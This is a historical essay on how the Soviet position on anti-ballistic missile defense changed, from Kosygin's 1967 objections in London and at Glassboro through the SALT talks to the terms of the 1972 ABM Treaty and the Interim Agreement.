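Kosygin was less accommodating in public. At a London news conference on 9 February, he said that defensive systems did not cause arms races and were instead "a factor preventing the annihilation of people" (Anderson, *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, The New York Times, 1967). According to the paper's editorial *Kosygin Opens a Door* (1967), he implied that the Moscow system was "not a factor in the arms race". This was wrong, because the Pentagon was already preparing MIRVs partly in response to that system. The US Air Force also planned to destroy it. American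 war plans during the Cold War opened with massive attacks on Soviet missile defenses, so the defenses gave American planners more targets (Unredacted, *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites*, 2017).

Kosygin also doubted Britain's motives for making the argument. He said that Britain was not building an ABM system and asked whether it was trying to save the Americans money. Britain had its own reason to worry, because a Soviet defense too thin to stop an American attack might still stop a British one. Stoddart explains in *The Wilson Government and British Responses to Anti-Ballistic Missiles, 1964-1970* that Britain's bombers were becoming less able to get through and that its Polaris missile submarines would not be fully deployed until the early 1970s. Kosygin could reasonably have discounted the British as interested parties,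 though that has no bearing on whether their argument was sound.

### "Killing people in the cheapest possible way"

Kosygin told the British that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy than defensive ones. He asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". He made the same complaint at Glassboro.

This misstates McNamara's use of the cost comparison. He was using it to predict that a defense would fail, not to choose the cheaper of two ways to spend money on security. He reasoned that the other side could restore its ability to do damage for less than the defense had cost. If he was right, money spent on defense saves few lives. Brown made roughly this point in his answer in London, as did McNamara in his protest at Glassboro.

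Kosygin accepted more of the cost argument than McNamara's figures supported. By those figures, offsetting a defense could cost more than building it if Soviet leaders insisted on being able to inflict a high enough level of destruction. Kosygin could have asked for the calculations and disputed them, but he treated the cost advantage of offense as obvious and the reasoning as immoral.

The moral complaint is harder to dismiss than the economic one. McNamara advised against a defense that, by his own estimates, would save some lives even after the Soviets responded, and Brennan objected to his reasoning on similar grounds. In the surviving accounts, neither Brown nor McNamara explained why a government should leave its people exposed when it could protect some of them. They could have answered that both populations would end up no safer and both governments poorer, but that too was a prediction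 Kosygin would have had to trust.

Kosygin asked the British whether relying on offensive or defensive systems was more conducive to peace. His own government was in a poor position to press the point because it was building both. According to McNamara's Department of Defense draft of December 1966, the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs in hardened silos faster than American intelligence had forecast a year earlier.

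### Where the saved money would go

Kosygin's best objection, which he made twice, was that if both sides scrapped their ABM plans, the money would go into offensive weapons. Wilson answered "not in this country", which was true but didn't address the objection, since Britain had no ABM program to cancel. Brown said again that he wanted to stop the arms race.

Soviet officers had noticed the same problem. In December 1966 Fleet Admiral Vladimir Kasatonov, the second-ranking officer of the Soviet navy, told the US Army attaché in Moscow that the two countries' thinking was diverging. He said the Americans were pressing on with offensive missiles, especially Poseidon, while the Soviets were deploying defenses. The CIA included the conversation in *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967), a collection of public and private remarks that it finished on 8 February, while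 Kosygin was in London.

Kosygin turned out to be largely right. The United States began deploying the MIRVs it had already planned in 1970 and kept adding them after the 1972 treaty limited Soviet defenses. An agreement on ABMs alone would not have prevented these deployments.

But the MIRV program also supports the American argument, because the Moscow system had helped to bring it about. McNamara was right that defenses would provoke an offensive buildup, though a weapons program can outlast its original justification, so Kosygin was also right that giving up defenses would not by itself end the buildup. Kosygin was less convincing when he argued that money saved on ABM would go to missiles. Nothing he told the British showed that it would, and the Americans were paying for the missiles without having canceled their defense.

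The Americans also offered to limit offensive weapons, which answered this objection only in principle, because in 1967 neither government had proposed numerical limits.

### If everyone had a perfect defense

Kosygin also suggested that if all countries could perfect their missile defenses, "mankind could live in peace", because nuclear war would have been neutralized. The British record contains no direct reply.

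*Status of the Development of the Antiballistic Missile Systems*, a statement to Congress published that month, conceded that a "true shield" would have caused no controversy and that the United States would have deployed one long before. The Nike-Zeus system had intercepted 10 of 14 target missiles in tests in 1962 and 1963, but its designers then realized that a real attacker would hide its warheads among decoys.

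Soviet officers knew as well as the Americans did that a missile defense could be overcome. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet long-range missile force, wrote in Izvestia in November 1963 that no existing defense could stop a nuclear missile attack, because the missiles were so fast and real ones were hard to tell from dummies. In November 1966 Marshal Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, told the American attaché that an ABM system, like any defense, could be overcome to some extent. He said that neither country could fully protect itself or seriously consider attacking, because each could destroy the other. This was close to McNamara's view of deterrence, though the vocabulary differed. Yet Zakharov also said that the Soviet Union was deploying an ABM system.

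Kosygin's hope depended on a technology that his own senior officers did not expect to have soon. He also did not account for the period when one country's defenses would be ahead of the other's. The country that was ahead would have looked to the other as though it was preparing to fight a nuclear war and survive. A more modest plan, in which both sides first cut their missiles and then built defenses against the few that remained, would have avoided some of this difficulty. Kosygin wanted both disarmament and defenses, but in London he did not combine them into such a plan.

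### Limits on offensive weapons too

Kosygin's last objection was that limiting defenses alone was unfair. He made it in two forms, the more ambitious of which was a call for a "lucid program" to give up all nuclear weapons. He said that if 50 or 100 countries supported such a program, they could coerce the rest, but he did not explain how. He told the British that if they agreed to complete nuclear disarmament, they ought to say so in public. Brown replied that he trusted both governments favored total disarmament. Waiting for a disarmament program would have postponed limits on ABMs indefinitely.

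The narrower Soviet objection was a demand that any talks cover offensive missiles, and the Americans had accepted it before Kosygin left for London. Cleveland told NATO that on 18 January Dobrynin had informed Rusk that Moscow would listen to proposals if they included offensive systems, and that on 27 January Thompson had passed on a message from Johnson to Kosygin agreeing to consider them. Ten days later, in London, Kosygin described the American position as "Let's not have ABMs, let's develop offensive weapons because they are cheaper".

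Kosygin may have been scoring a point, and Brown had asked only about ABMs. But Soviet officials had some reason to doubt the American offer. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin 2021) quotes Dobrynin's memory of a lunch in January 1964 with William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster suggested that both countries give up major ABM systems, which he thought would cost at least $15 to $20 billion. He does not mention offensive missiles in the quoted passage. According to *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events* (Timerbaev 2023), Moscow had Dobrynin sound Foster out in March 1966 about limiting ABMs and offensive missiles together, and Foster was unenthusiastic.

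Johnson's government had also made broader offers. Around New Year 1965, Johnson sent Kosygin and Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet head of state, a message proposing a verified freeze on existing offensive and defensive systems. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Wants A Halt To Arms Race*, American officials said in December 1966 that they had suggested a general freeze at the Geneva disarmament conference that year and had received no favorable response.

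A freeze on both offensive and defensive weapons answered the complaint that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses, but the bargain was still unequal. The United States was well ahead in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have preserved that lead and stopped work on the Moscow system. Thompson assured Dobrynin in August that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage, but the earlier proposals had made it reasonable to suspect that it was.

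This was the only one of Kosygin's objections that diplomats could address, and the Soviet government soon dropped the others as conditions for talks. On 15 February Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that Kosygin had told the London news conference he was ready to discuss averting a new arms race in both offensive and defensive weapons. Pravda's account was much more welcoming than the words Anderson quoted from the same event. On 27 February Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", as quoted by the Office of the Historian. By August 1968 he was corresponding with Johnson about negotiations on both kinds of weapon (Kosygin, 1968, *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*).

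### Talensky and the public case for defense

Kosygin's arguments in London had Soviet precedents. The best-known Soviet defense of ABM systems was by Major General Nikolai Talensky, in the October 1964 issue of the journal International Affairs. The CIA included a long extract in its survey.

Talensky began by arguing from military history that new weapons had often worked best when they first appeared, before anyone had developed a way to fight them. He expected nuclear missiles to follow the same pattern. He also thought that a sound military system combined offense with defense, and that having both would make a peace-loving country safer and better able to restrain an aggressor. In his view, only a country unwilling to give up an aggressive policy would be unhappy about this.

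He also argued that a state whose security was based only on mutual deterrence depended directly on "the good will and designs of the other side", which he called a highly subjective and indefinite factor. An effective defense would reduce that dependence.

This criticism was serious because assured destruction offers no protection if the enemy's leaders act irrationally or lose control of their forces. But a defense reduces the dependence on those leaders only if the enemy cannot offset the defense. If the enemy adds enough warheads to restore the old level of damage, the defender is again relying on the enemy's restraint. Talensky's appeal to history does not settle the matter either, because the attackers in the history he described also kept improving.

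Talensky's claim about peace-loving countries also fails because it assumes that other governments can tell which countries are peaceful. He thought a strong missile force and an effective defense would together create stability. That combination worried American strategists most, because a Soviet Union that had both would have looked to them like a country preparing to strike first.

Another Soviet general, Colonel General Vladimir Tolubko, had used something close to McNamara's "action-reaction" idea four years before McNamara gave it that name. He wrote in the army newspaper in February 1963 that "any action gives rise to counteraction", so offensive missiles were bound to lead to weapons against them. Tolubko treated the missiles as the action and the defenses as the reaction, while McNamara started the sequence with the defenses. Kosygin also started with offensive weapons, telling Johnson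 at Glassboro that they were the real source of tension.

The CIA survey lists 126 public statements from 1960 to January 1967. The claims rose quickly and then became a little more modest.

| Date | What Soviet officials said in public |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Nothing can stop a ballistic missile |
| October 1961 | Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky: the problem of destroying missiles in flight has been solved |
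| July 1962 | Party leader Nikita Khrushchev: Soviet interceptors can hit a fly in space |
| 1962 | Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky: solved in principle, but missiles used in large numbers are still practically invulnerable |
| November 1964 | Moscow Radio, on the Galosh missile: it can destroy any ballistic missile at great distances |
| April 1966 | Malinovsky: air defenses can reliably destroy any aircraft and "many" missiles |

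Many of these statements were boasts, and they contradicted each other. Krylov wrote that no defense could stop a missile attack, then announced in Pravda a year later that the Soviet Union had solved the problem of interception. Officers in the missile force had reason to say that American defenses would fail, and officers in air defense had reason to say that Soviet ones would work. The CIA warned that the public claims were often propaganda, and it offered the survey as a working aid without an overall judgment. The statements are poor evidence of what the Moscow system could do, but they show how much a Soviet leader would have had to take back to call missile defense a mistake.

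### The interests behind the words

Kosygin probably resisted more because the Soviet Union was behind in offensive missiles than because of the moral objections he voiced. He told Wilson that the United States was doing less work on ABMs than the Soviet Union. A ban on defenses would have stopped competition in the one area where Moscow was ahead in deployment. The Soviet Union was also adding ICBMs quickly, so it could expect better terms if it waited.

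The Moscow system was also well under way. In January 1967 General Pavel Batov, a former deputy defense minister, told the American attaché that the high command had recommended deployment three or four years earlier, and that Malinovsky had taken the recommendation to the party and government. Later that month the attaché asked Major General Chernyshev, Zakharov's executive officer, whether the two countries might agree to limit ABMs. Chernyshev thought it hardly possible, because deployment had been going on for two or three years. "Perhaps the political people can reach some agreement," he said, "but I don't think so." He kept checking who was behind him, and by the end he appeared to be sweating.

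These remarks are hard to reconcile with Kosygin's statement that his government had taken no final decision. He may have meant a decision to extend the defense beyond Moscow, or he may have been keeping his options open. Chernyshev is not entirely reliable, since he implied that Leningrad had an ABM system too, while Cleveland told the allies in March that the network outside Moscow was probably for use against aircraft.

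Batov gave a military reason that Kosygin did not use in London. He admitted that no ABM system offered complete protection, but said that such a system made the enemy's task harder and guaranteed that part of the Soviet retaliatory force would survive. A secret Soviet military article of about 1962, which the CIA (1962) obtained and translated, similarly argued that dispersing, hiding and burying missiles had not removed the need for missile defense, despite the "obviously enormous cost". This argument is better than one that depends on a perfect shield, because a defense that stops only some warheads can still save some missiles. McNamara himself had offered Johnson a system to protect American silos. But the argument supports defending missile fields and command posts much more than it supports defending the whole country.

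Batov also spoke of the military's duty to protect the Soviet people as far as it could. His generation associated that duty with Germany's surprise attack in June 1941, after which the German army came close to Moscow. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war. Kosygin had helped to organize the evacuation of Soviet industry and had worked in Leningrad during the siege. In Weiss's notes, he does not mention any of this to the British, so its influence on him is a plausible guess. Under the American proposal to leave cities undefended, men with these memories would have had to rely on the enemy's restraint. Timerbaev, a Soviet arms control diplomat, remembered an older man who used to ask him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defense.

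China was a more immediate concern. Kosygin told Wilson that the Chinese had stopped building housing and cut already low wages to get nuclear missiles, and that this "certainly did not suit the Soviet Union". On 16 February, just after he returned home, Pravda's editorial *The Anti-Soviet Policy of Communist China* (1967) attacked the Chinese government. A thin defense might have helped against a small Chinese force, as Washington argued for Sentinel later that year. In London, though, Kosygin cited China as a reason for nuclear disarmament. The idea that he also wanted a defense against China comes from Thompson's question in August and Dobrynin's agreement, not from Kosygin.

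Kosygin could not have settled any of this alone. Batov claimed the high command was unanimous in thinking an ABM system essential. A general talking to a foreign attaché would naturally present a united front, but Dobrynin's complaint about technical objections suggests that the military's opinion carried weight. American officials thought Kosygin was losing ground to Brezhnev. NATO (1967) analysts judged Kosygin's authority undisturbed, but they also thought the collective leadership was avoiding major innovations on controversial subjects, especially in the fiftieth anniversary year of the revolution. They saw no major change in military doctrine after Marshal Andrei Grechko replaced Malinovsky, who had died. Even if McNamara had fully convinced him, Kosygin would have needed to persuade his colleagues to halt a program that the armed forces had recommended and his government had publicly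 praised for years.

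## How did the Soviet position move between 1964 and the 1972 treaty?

Kosygin's colleagues were less united behind missile defense than the generals claimed. Some Soviet diplomats had doubted it for years, and by March 1966 the Soviet government was privately exploring limits on ABM systems, provided that the same agreement covered offensive missiles. At Glassboro in June 1967, Kosygin asked McNamara for limits on both, and the two governments signed a version of this in May 1972.

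### A note to the Central Committee

At lunch on 16 January 1964, William Foster suggested to Dobrynin that both countries give up large ABM systems. This is the earliest known American approach, and Timerbaev thought it was probably the first. He says McNamara also took part in the conversation, but the passage of Dobrynin's memoir that Nazarkin quotes mentions only Foster. Other Americans then made similar appeals to Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, and to Soviet scholars who attended the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival states discussed nuclear weapons.

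Kirill Novikov, who became head of the Foreign Ministry's international organizations division in 1964, told Timerbaev to collect these messages. By Timerbaev's account, Novikov believed that the Soviet Union could not build an effective defense of its whole territory, or even of a smaller area, and that trying to would only provoke the United States into adding offensive missiles. Novikov held this view well before McNamara made the same argument to Kosygin.

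In late 1965 or early 1966 Novikov went on vacation, leaving Timerbaev instructions to raise the subject with Gromyko at a good moment. The proposal asked the Politburo only to have the relevant agencies study missile defense and work out a position for Soviet diplomacy. Gromyko understood the point at once and asked for a note to the party's Central Committee. Timerbaev brought it almost the next day, and Gromyko signed it on the spot. His only change was to strike out a three-month deadline in the attached draft decree.

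The note caused an uproar. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main theorists of the Soviet ABM system, telephoned Timerbaev on the government line and invited him to the Kremlin. Shchukin chaired the scientific council of the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons industries. He was the older man who asked Timerbaev, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defense, and he repeated the lesson over several visits.

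Shchukin did not get his way entirely. On 18 March 1966 Moscow instructed Dobrynin to sound out the Americans on limiting ABM systems and offensive missiles together. Foster reacted coolly, and the US government did not take up the idea. Timerbaev does not explain why Foster reacted this way, and the reaction is odd, because Johnson had already proposed a freeze on both kinds of weapon, which the Soviet government had not taken up.

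Timerbaev published these recollections about forty years later, and he had favored limits. He also gets some of the technical history wrong, writing that the United States already had missiles with MIRVs that could easily overcome the Moscow system, when it deployed none until 1970. He may therefore have attributed to Novikov some arguments that became common only later. His account of the paperwork is more believable, since he carried the note to Gromyko himself. For the March sounding he cites Dobrynin's memoir, so the two accounts of it are not independent.

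With the March instruction, Soviet leaders agreed to find out what the Americans would offer, without necessarily accepting Novikov's reasoning. Construction continued around Moscow, and officials still praised missile defense in public. But the instruction does show that Kosygin's demand at Glassboro for limits on both offensive and defensive weapons was an existing Soviet position, not something he made up over lunch to put McNamara off.

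### From a promise to talk to the first meeting

On 2 March 1967 Johnson announced that Moscow had agreed to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. Thompson met Gromyko three weeks later to try to arrange the talks, according to AP's *U.S., Russia Meet On Missile Talks* (1967). They did not set a date, and Kosygin would not name one at Glassboro.

Little happened in the following months. Thompson described his first year back in Moscow as "no hits, no runs, and I hope no errors". According to the Office of the Historian, Dobrynin told Kohler that Moscow had no fixed policy. He said Soviet leaders discussed each matter as it came up and meant to keep relations with Washington "low key" as long as the Vietnam War lasted.

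In January 1968 Rusk told Thompson to press Kosygin again for official talks, and in June Kosygin agreed. On 1 July 1968, the day they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments announced that they would soon begin negotiating on the "comprehensive" limitation and reduction of both offensive missiles and defenses against them. Timerbaev italicized "comprehensive" when quoting the announcement, because it was what Moscow had wanted since 1966.

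Nazarkin thought the choice of day was deliberate. Article VI of the new treaty called for negotiations on disarmament, and the countries giving up nuclear weapons wanted the two largest nuclear powers to do their part. Kosygin therefore had a reason, unrelated to McNamara's argument, to agree to talks. Even so, he had dropped the condition he set at Glassboro, that Vietnam and the Middle East must come first. Neither conflict was settled in July 1968, though peace talks on Vietnam had opened in Paris that May.

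On 19 August 1968 the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October, and the next day Kosygin proposed that delegations start the talks in Geneva on 30 September. Johnson planned to announce both on 21 August. On the night of 20 August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms of its Communist government, and Johnson postponed the announcement.

Johnson did not want to give up the summit. In mid-November Rostow reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go", and the Americans suggested meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 December. But Richard Nixon, who had just won the presidential election, let Moscow know that he seriously objected. Henry Kissinger, his choice for national security adviser, told a Soviet diplomat that a summit before the inauguration could serve only as propaganda to embarrass the new government. The Soviets never gave Johnson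 a firm answer.

Nixon's officials then spent the first half of 1969 reviewing their position. On 5 May Thompson, who had left the Moscow embassy, had Dobrynin to dinner. Thompson's record of their conversation is in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, a State Department collection of documents from that year. Dobrynin said the delay had caused great suspicion in Moscow, as had American charges that the Soviet Union was building forces for a first strike. Soviet leaders also resented American press reports that economic pressure was making them eager for talks. They had ordered him not to raise the subject.

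Dobrynin also explained how his government made such decisions. He said that Thompson had only needed to convince the secretary of state and the president, while he himself had to win over a majority of the Politburo, and the support of both Brezhnev and Kosygin was not enough. Proposals usually reached the Politburo in a form that allowed only a yes or a no, on an agenda that might have sixty items. The position it had approved for the canceled 1968 talks contained only general principles, with details to follow once the delegation knew what kind of agreement the Americans had in mind. Dobrynin had an interest in making his job sound hard, but his account fits what happened in 1970, when Soviet negotiators responded quickly to a specific offer after years of generalities.

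During the summer it was the Soviets who delayed. Nixon's officials had confidently predicted an August start, but according to Time's *Arms Control What Can SALT Halt* they heard only "hints, evasions and half-promises" until Dobrynin secretly visited the White House in October. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, more than thirteen months after the date Kosygin had proposed. Most of that delay came from the invasion and the change of presidents and had little to do with missile defense.

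### What the Soviets said in Helsinki

The first round of the SALT talks lasted five weeks, and neither side made binding proposals. According to the National Security Archive's *SALT Negotiating Paper* (1969), the United States planned to explain its thinking on strategic weapons and learn as much as possible about Soviet thinking.

In February 1967 Kosygin told reporters in London that defensive systems did not cause arms races. Less than three years later, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, surprised the Americans by expressing the concern Kosygin had dismissed, saying he was worried that ABM systems were destabilizing. The historian William Burr recounts Semenov's statement in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

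In January 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets most likely wanted a limited missile defense system that could stop an attack by a third country. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." Burr thinks Kissinger missed how far the Soviets were retreating from their old enthusiasm for missile defense.

Early in February Gerard Smith, who headed the American delegation, had lunch at the Soviet embassy with Dobrynin and Yuly Vorontsov, the embassy's counselor. By Smith's account, which the U.S. Department of State has published, both men kept returning to Safeguard, the American ABM program of 1969. Smith told them that the United States had concluded five years earlier that defending the whole country against Soviet missiles was impractical, and that it was worried about China, but they did not believe him. Soviet officials, who had defended their own ABM system against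 American criticism in 1967, were now complaining about the American one.

At the same lunch, Smith repeated Semenov's remark that the Soviets, after scolding McNamara for years in their press, had come to have a very high regard for him. Dobrynin did not contradict this. The remark is the nearest thing to a Soviet acknowledgment that McNamara had been right, but it was reported secondhand and concerned McNamara himself, not his views. Semenov may have meant only that McNamara compared well with his successors. The Soviets also had a new reason to agree with McNamara about ABM systems, since the United States was now building one.

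The US government had moved away from McNamara's position. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing such retaliation would be less resolute in a crisis. McNamara had wanted both sides to be confident that they could retaliate, so the American negotiators in Helsinki represented a White House that had doubts about the argument the Soviets were beginning to accept.

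### The offer to defend only the capitals

Nixon's National Security Council met on 25 March 1970 to prepare for the next round, in Vienna. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* lists the four options Nixon then asked officials to develop.

| Option | Missile defense | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | The full Safeguard program | Allowed |
| Comprehensive I | None, or the capital only | Allowed |
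| Comprehensive II | None, or the capital only | Banned |
| Reductions | Not specified in the summary; both sides make large cuts in stages | Allowed |

The proposals the Americans took to Vienna in April included limiting each side to an ABM system around its capital. Burr found the origin of this offer unclear, though Kissinger apparently chose it. Burr suggests that Kissinger and Nixon may have expected the Soviets to refuse, because both men believed Moscow wanted a wider defense against China. A refusal would have made it easier to persuade Congress to fund Safeguard.

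Within days the Soviet delegation showed interest in the idea. By 28 April Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, was worried that members of Congress would hear about it and lose what enthusiasm they had for Safeguard. Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to Kissinger, thought the Soviet response was somewhat equivocal, and Sonnenfeldt predicted that Moscow would soon back out. But the Soviets firmly repeated their acceptance in August. More than a year later Kissinger told Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he could not understand how the United States had come to accept the idea.

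The Soviets agreed quickly, but they gave up relatively little. The offer let them keep the defense they already had around Moscow, while the United States, which had none around Washington, would have to stop what it was building. The Soviets did give up the option of extending their defense to other cities, and with it any broad defense against China. In June 1970 Kissinger was still telling Nixon that Moscow understood a limited agreement as one that allowed defenses against third countries, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The system the Soviets kept could have defended only Moscow against those countries.

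### The deadlock over offensive weapons

With the capital-only idea broadly accepted, the talks stalled on offensive weapons. The Soviets wanted any agreement to count every weapon that could reach Soviet territory, including American nuclear forces based in Europe, which negotiators called forward-based systems. The historian Giordana Pulcini explains in *The 1972 Moscow Summit* that the Americans could not accept this because of their commitments to NATO allies. On 4 August 1970 the American delegation proposed a ceiling of 1,900 missiles and long-range bombers for each side, of which no more than 1,710 could be missiles. The proposal left out the forces in Europe, and the talks made no progress through the winter.

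The Soviets then began to press for an agreement on ABM systems first. In 1967 Kosygin had complained, wrongly, that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses, but now his government was proposing this and the Americans were refusing. The National Reconnaissance Office's *NSDM 102* (1971) paraphrases the delegation's March 1971 instructions, which stated that the United States could not accept a separate ABM agreement.

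Timerbaev, in a passage that Nazarkin reprints, describes the opening of SALT differently, saying that the Americans mainly wanted to limit defenses and the Soviets mainly wanted to limit offensive weapons. His account fits 1967 better than 1970. By 1970 the Soviet Union was adding ICBMs quickly and the United States was not, so each government wanted to begin with the program in which the other was gaining.

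Kissinger and Dobrynin had begun trying to break the deadlock in January 1971, in talks they kept secret from their own delegations. They discussed a separate ABM agreement along with a freeze on offensive missiles. Kissinger reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that on 15 March Dobrynin handed over a one-page draft in which the ABM agreement would come first, with only a promise to keep negotiating about offensive weapons.

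Meanwhile, the American delegation in Vienna made a different offer. On 26 March, Smith proposed that the United States defend four missile fields while the Soviet Union defended Moscow. Petr Pleshakov, a Soviet deputy minister of the radio industry, questioned the Americans sharply but with good humor. The Soviets thought the idea absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to their earlier proposal.

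In early May Semenov mentioned to Smith a possible deal in which the ABM agreement came first and the freeze later. Kissinger was furious because the official negotiators were getting close to the bargain he wanted Nixon to get credit for. On 11 May he telephoned Dobrynin and accused Moscow of bad faith. He used the quarrel to press for a quick settlement and refused to treat the capital-only defense as already agreed, a point the Soviets conceded.

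Nixon announced the compromise on 20 May 1971. The two governments would negotiate an ABM agreement and, at the same time, a more limited arrangement on offensive weapons. The Soviets got a separate ABM agreement. The Americans kept their forces in Europe out of the deal and got a freeze on Soviet missile building without waiting for a second round of talks. A year had passed since the Soviets first showed interest in defending only the capitals, and the negotiators had spent most of it discussing offensive weapons.

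### Writing the treaty

The delegations spent the next twelve months working on the text. On 30 November 1971 the Soviet delegate Shchukin proposed that the treaty "exclude the possibility of the defense of the territory of the country". Less than six years earlier, he had asked Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defense.

The American delegation suspected that the Soviets were offering this broad promise as a substitute for specific limits on radars and future weapons. Smith was more impressed, and told Kissinger on 8 December that the proposal was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. Both could have been right. Shchukin was still resisting a ban on future ABM weapons, such as lasers. He said that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown, and on 10 December he asked why a better and cheaper component should be illegal if it did the same job as an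 old one. He seems to have accepted that neither country would defend its whole territory, while still wanting to improve the defense of Moscow. He was also speaking for a delegation, so the proposal is better evidence of his government's position than of his own beliefs.

A small group did much of the drafting. It included Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, and two Soviet officials, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov. Both Soviets secretly wore recorders so that their military could check that they had given nothing away. In January 1972 Grinevsky hinted that other members of his delegation, presumably the officers, would not yield on future weapons. The Soviets accepted the American position later that month, on condition that it went into an agreed statement attached to the treaty. They had also asked that the agreement be a treaty because they thought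 the subject was important enough, and Smith consented on 7 January.

The number of sites took longer to settle. After the Soviets rejected four American sites to one Soviet site, the Americans tried three to one and then two to one. The two sides came close to a solution in April 1972, when Garthoff, on a flight back to Helsinki from a skiing trip in Lapland, gave his personal view that each country might defend its capital and one missile field. The Soviets treated this as an official offer. When Kissinger arrived in Moscow on a secret visit a few days later, Brezhnev read him the same terms from a note and called them a "reflection of your proposal to us". Kissinger was irritated but accepted the terms.

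The last serious dispute was about radar. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, take years to build. A government could produce interceptors faster and store them out of sight, so a country that already had the radars could expand a small defense into a national one fairly quickly. The Americans wanted to limit such radars outside the permitted sites to three million watt-square meters, calculated by multiplying a radar's average power by the area of its antenna. In May the Soviets tried to raise the limit to 50 million, perhaps under pressure from the military, but they accepted three million just before the summit.

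Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Typists were still redoing parts of it after the American delegation arrived for the ceremony.

### What the two governments agreed to

| Subject | Terms of the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|
| National defense | Neither side may deploy ABM systems to defend its whole territory |
| Sites | Each side may defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, at least 1,300 kilometers apart |
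| Interceptors | No more than 100 at each site, all within a circle of 150-kilometer radius |
| Radars | Limits on ABM radars and other large phased-array radars; new early-warning radars must stand on the country's edge and face outward |
| Other ABM systems | No developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers |
| Aircraft defenses | Neither side may give them the ability to stop long-range missiles |
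| Verification | Each side watches the other with its own satellites and other means, and may not interfere with the other's |
| Duration | Unlimited, but either side may withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" jeopardize its "supreme interests" |

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Dobrynin had told Smith in February 1970 that Moscow was very strongly against on-site inspection in a first agreement, although it did not rule out inspection later. Satellites were good enough for verification because launchers and large radars are hard to hide. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would handle questions about compliance.

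The treaty did not require the Soviet Union to dismantle anything around Moscow. It had 64 interceptors there and could have added 36 more under the treaty. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that cut each side to one site. The Soviets kept Moscow and never built a site at a missile field. The Americans, who never built a site at Washington, kept the one at the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress shut it down soon afterward.

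The limits on offensive weapons were much weaker. The Interim Agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day, froze each side's ballistic missile launchers for five years. It banned new ICBM silos and let a country add submarine missiles if it retired older launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Kissinger had casually agreed in his private talks with Dobrynin to leave out submarine missiles, and he got them back in only by accepting a ceiling of 62 Soviet submarines with 950 launchers.

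The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, as Pulcini points out, so both countries could deploy MIRVs almost without restriction. Kosygin had demanded limits on offense and defense together, and his government formally got both, but the offensive limits were loose and temporary, while the defensive ones were strict and permanent. Smith had stated for the record on 9 May that the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years.

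### Counting the years

The Soviet Union is usually said to have taken five years to accept limits on missile defense, from the lunch at Glassboro to the signing in Moscow. Other starting points are at least as reasonable, and so is an earlier end point, April 1970, when Soviet negotiators first showed interest in a specific and very low limit.

| Starting point | Time to Soviet interest in a capital-only limit, April 1970 | Time to the treaty, May 1972 |
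|---|---|---|
| Foster's lunch with Dobrynin, January 1964 | 6 years 3 months | 8 years 4 months |
| Foreign Ministry note, around January 1966 | about 4 years 4 months | about 6 years 5 months |
| Dobrynin's instruction, March 1966 | 4 years 1 month | 6 years 2 months |
| Glassboro, June 1967 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Announcement of talks, July 1968 | 1 year 10 months | 3 years 11 months |
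| Opening in Helsinki, November 1969 | 5 months | 2 years 6 months |

Any measure of how long it took to change the Soviet position should start in 1964, when American officials first raised the idea of limiting missile defense with a Soviet ambassador. In the three years before Glassboro, Soviet diplomats heard the idea, argued over it and began to act on it. The position first changed fairly soon, in the two years and two months between Foster's lunch and Dobrynin's instruction. Moscow went from building an ABM system with no interest in limits to asking privately what limits might look like.

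Some of the later delay had nothing to do with persuasion. Excluding the thirteen months lost between September 1968 and November 1969, the time to April 1970 falls from six years and three months to a little over five years. This adjustment is based on a guess that Moscow would have responded to the same offer a year earlier, when it had fewer missiles and the United States had not yet started on Safeguard. Moscow might have accepted even sooner if the Americans had offered to let it keep the Moscow system, which they did not do until April 1970. Johnson's proposals for a freeze would have stopped work on that system before it was finished.

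## Did American scientists persuade the Soviet leadership?

Two political scientists trace the change in the Soviet position to conversations among scientists. Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), argued that a group of American experts worked out the ideas behind the ABM Treaty and that these ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), concluded that foreign scientists and activists sometimes had a crucial influence on Soviet security policy, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

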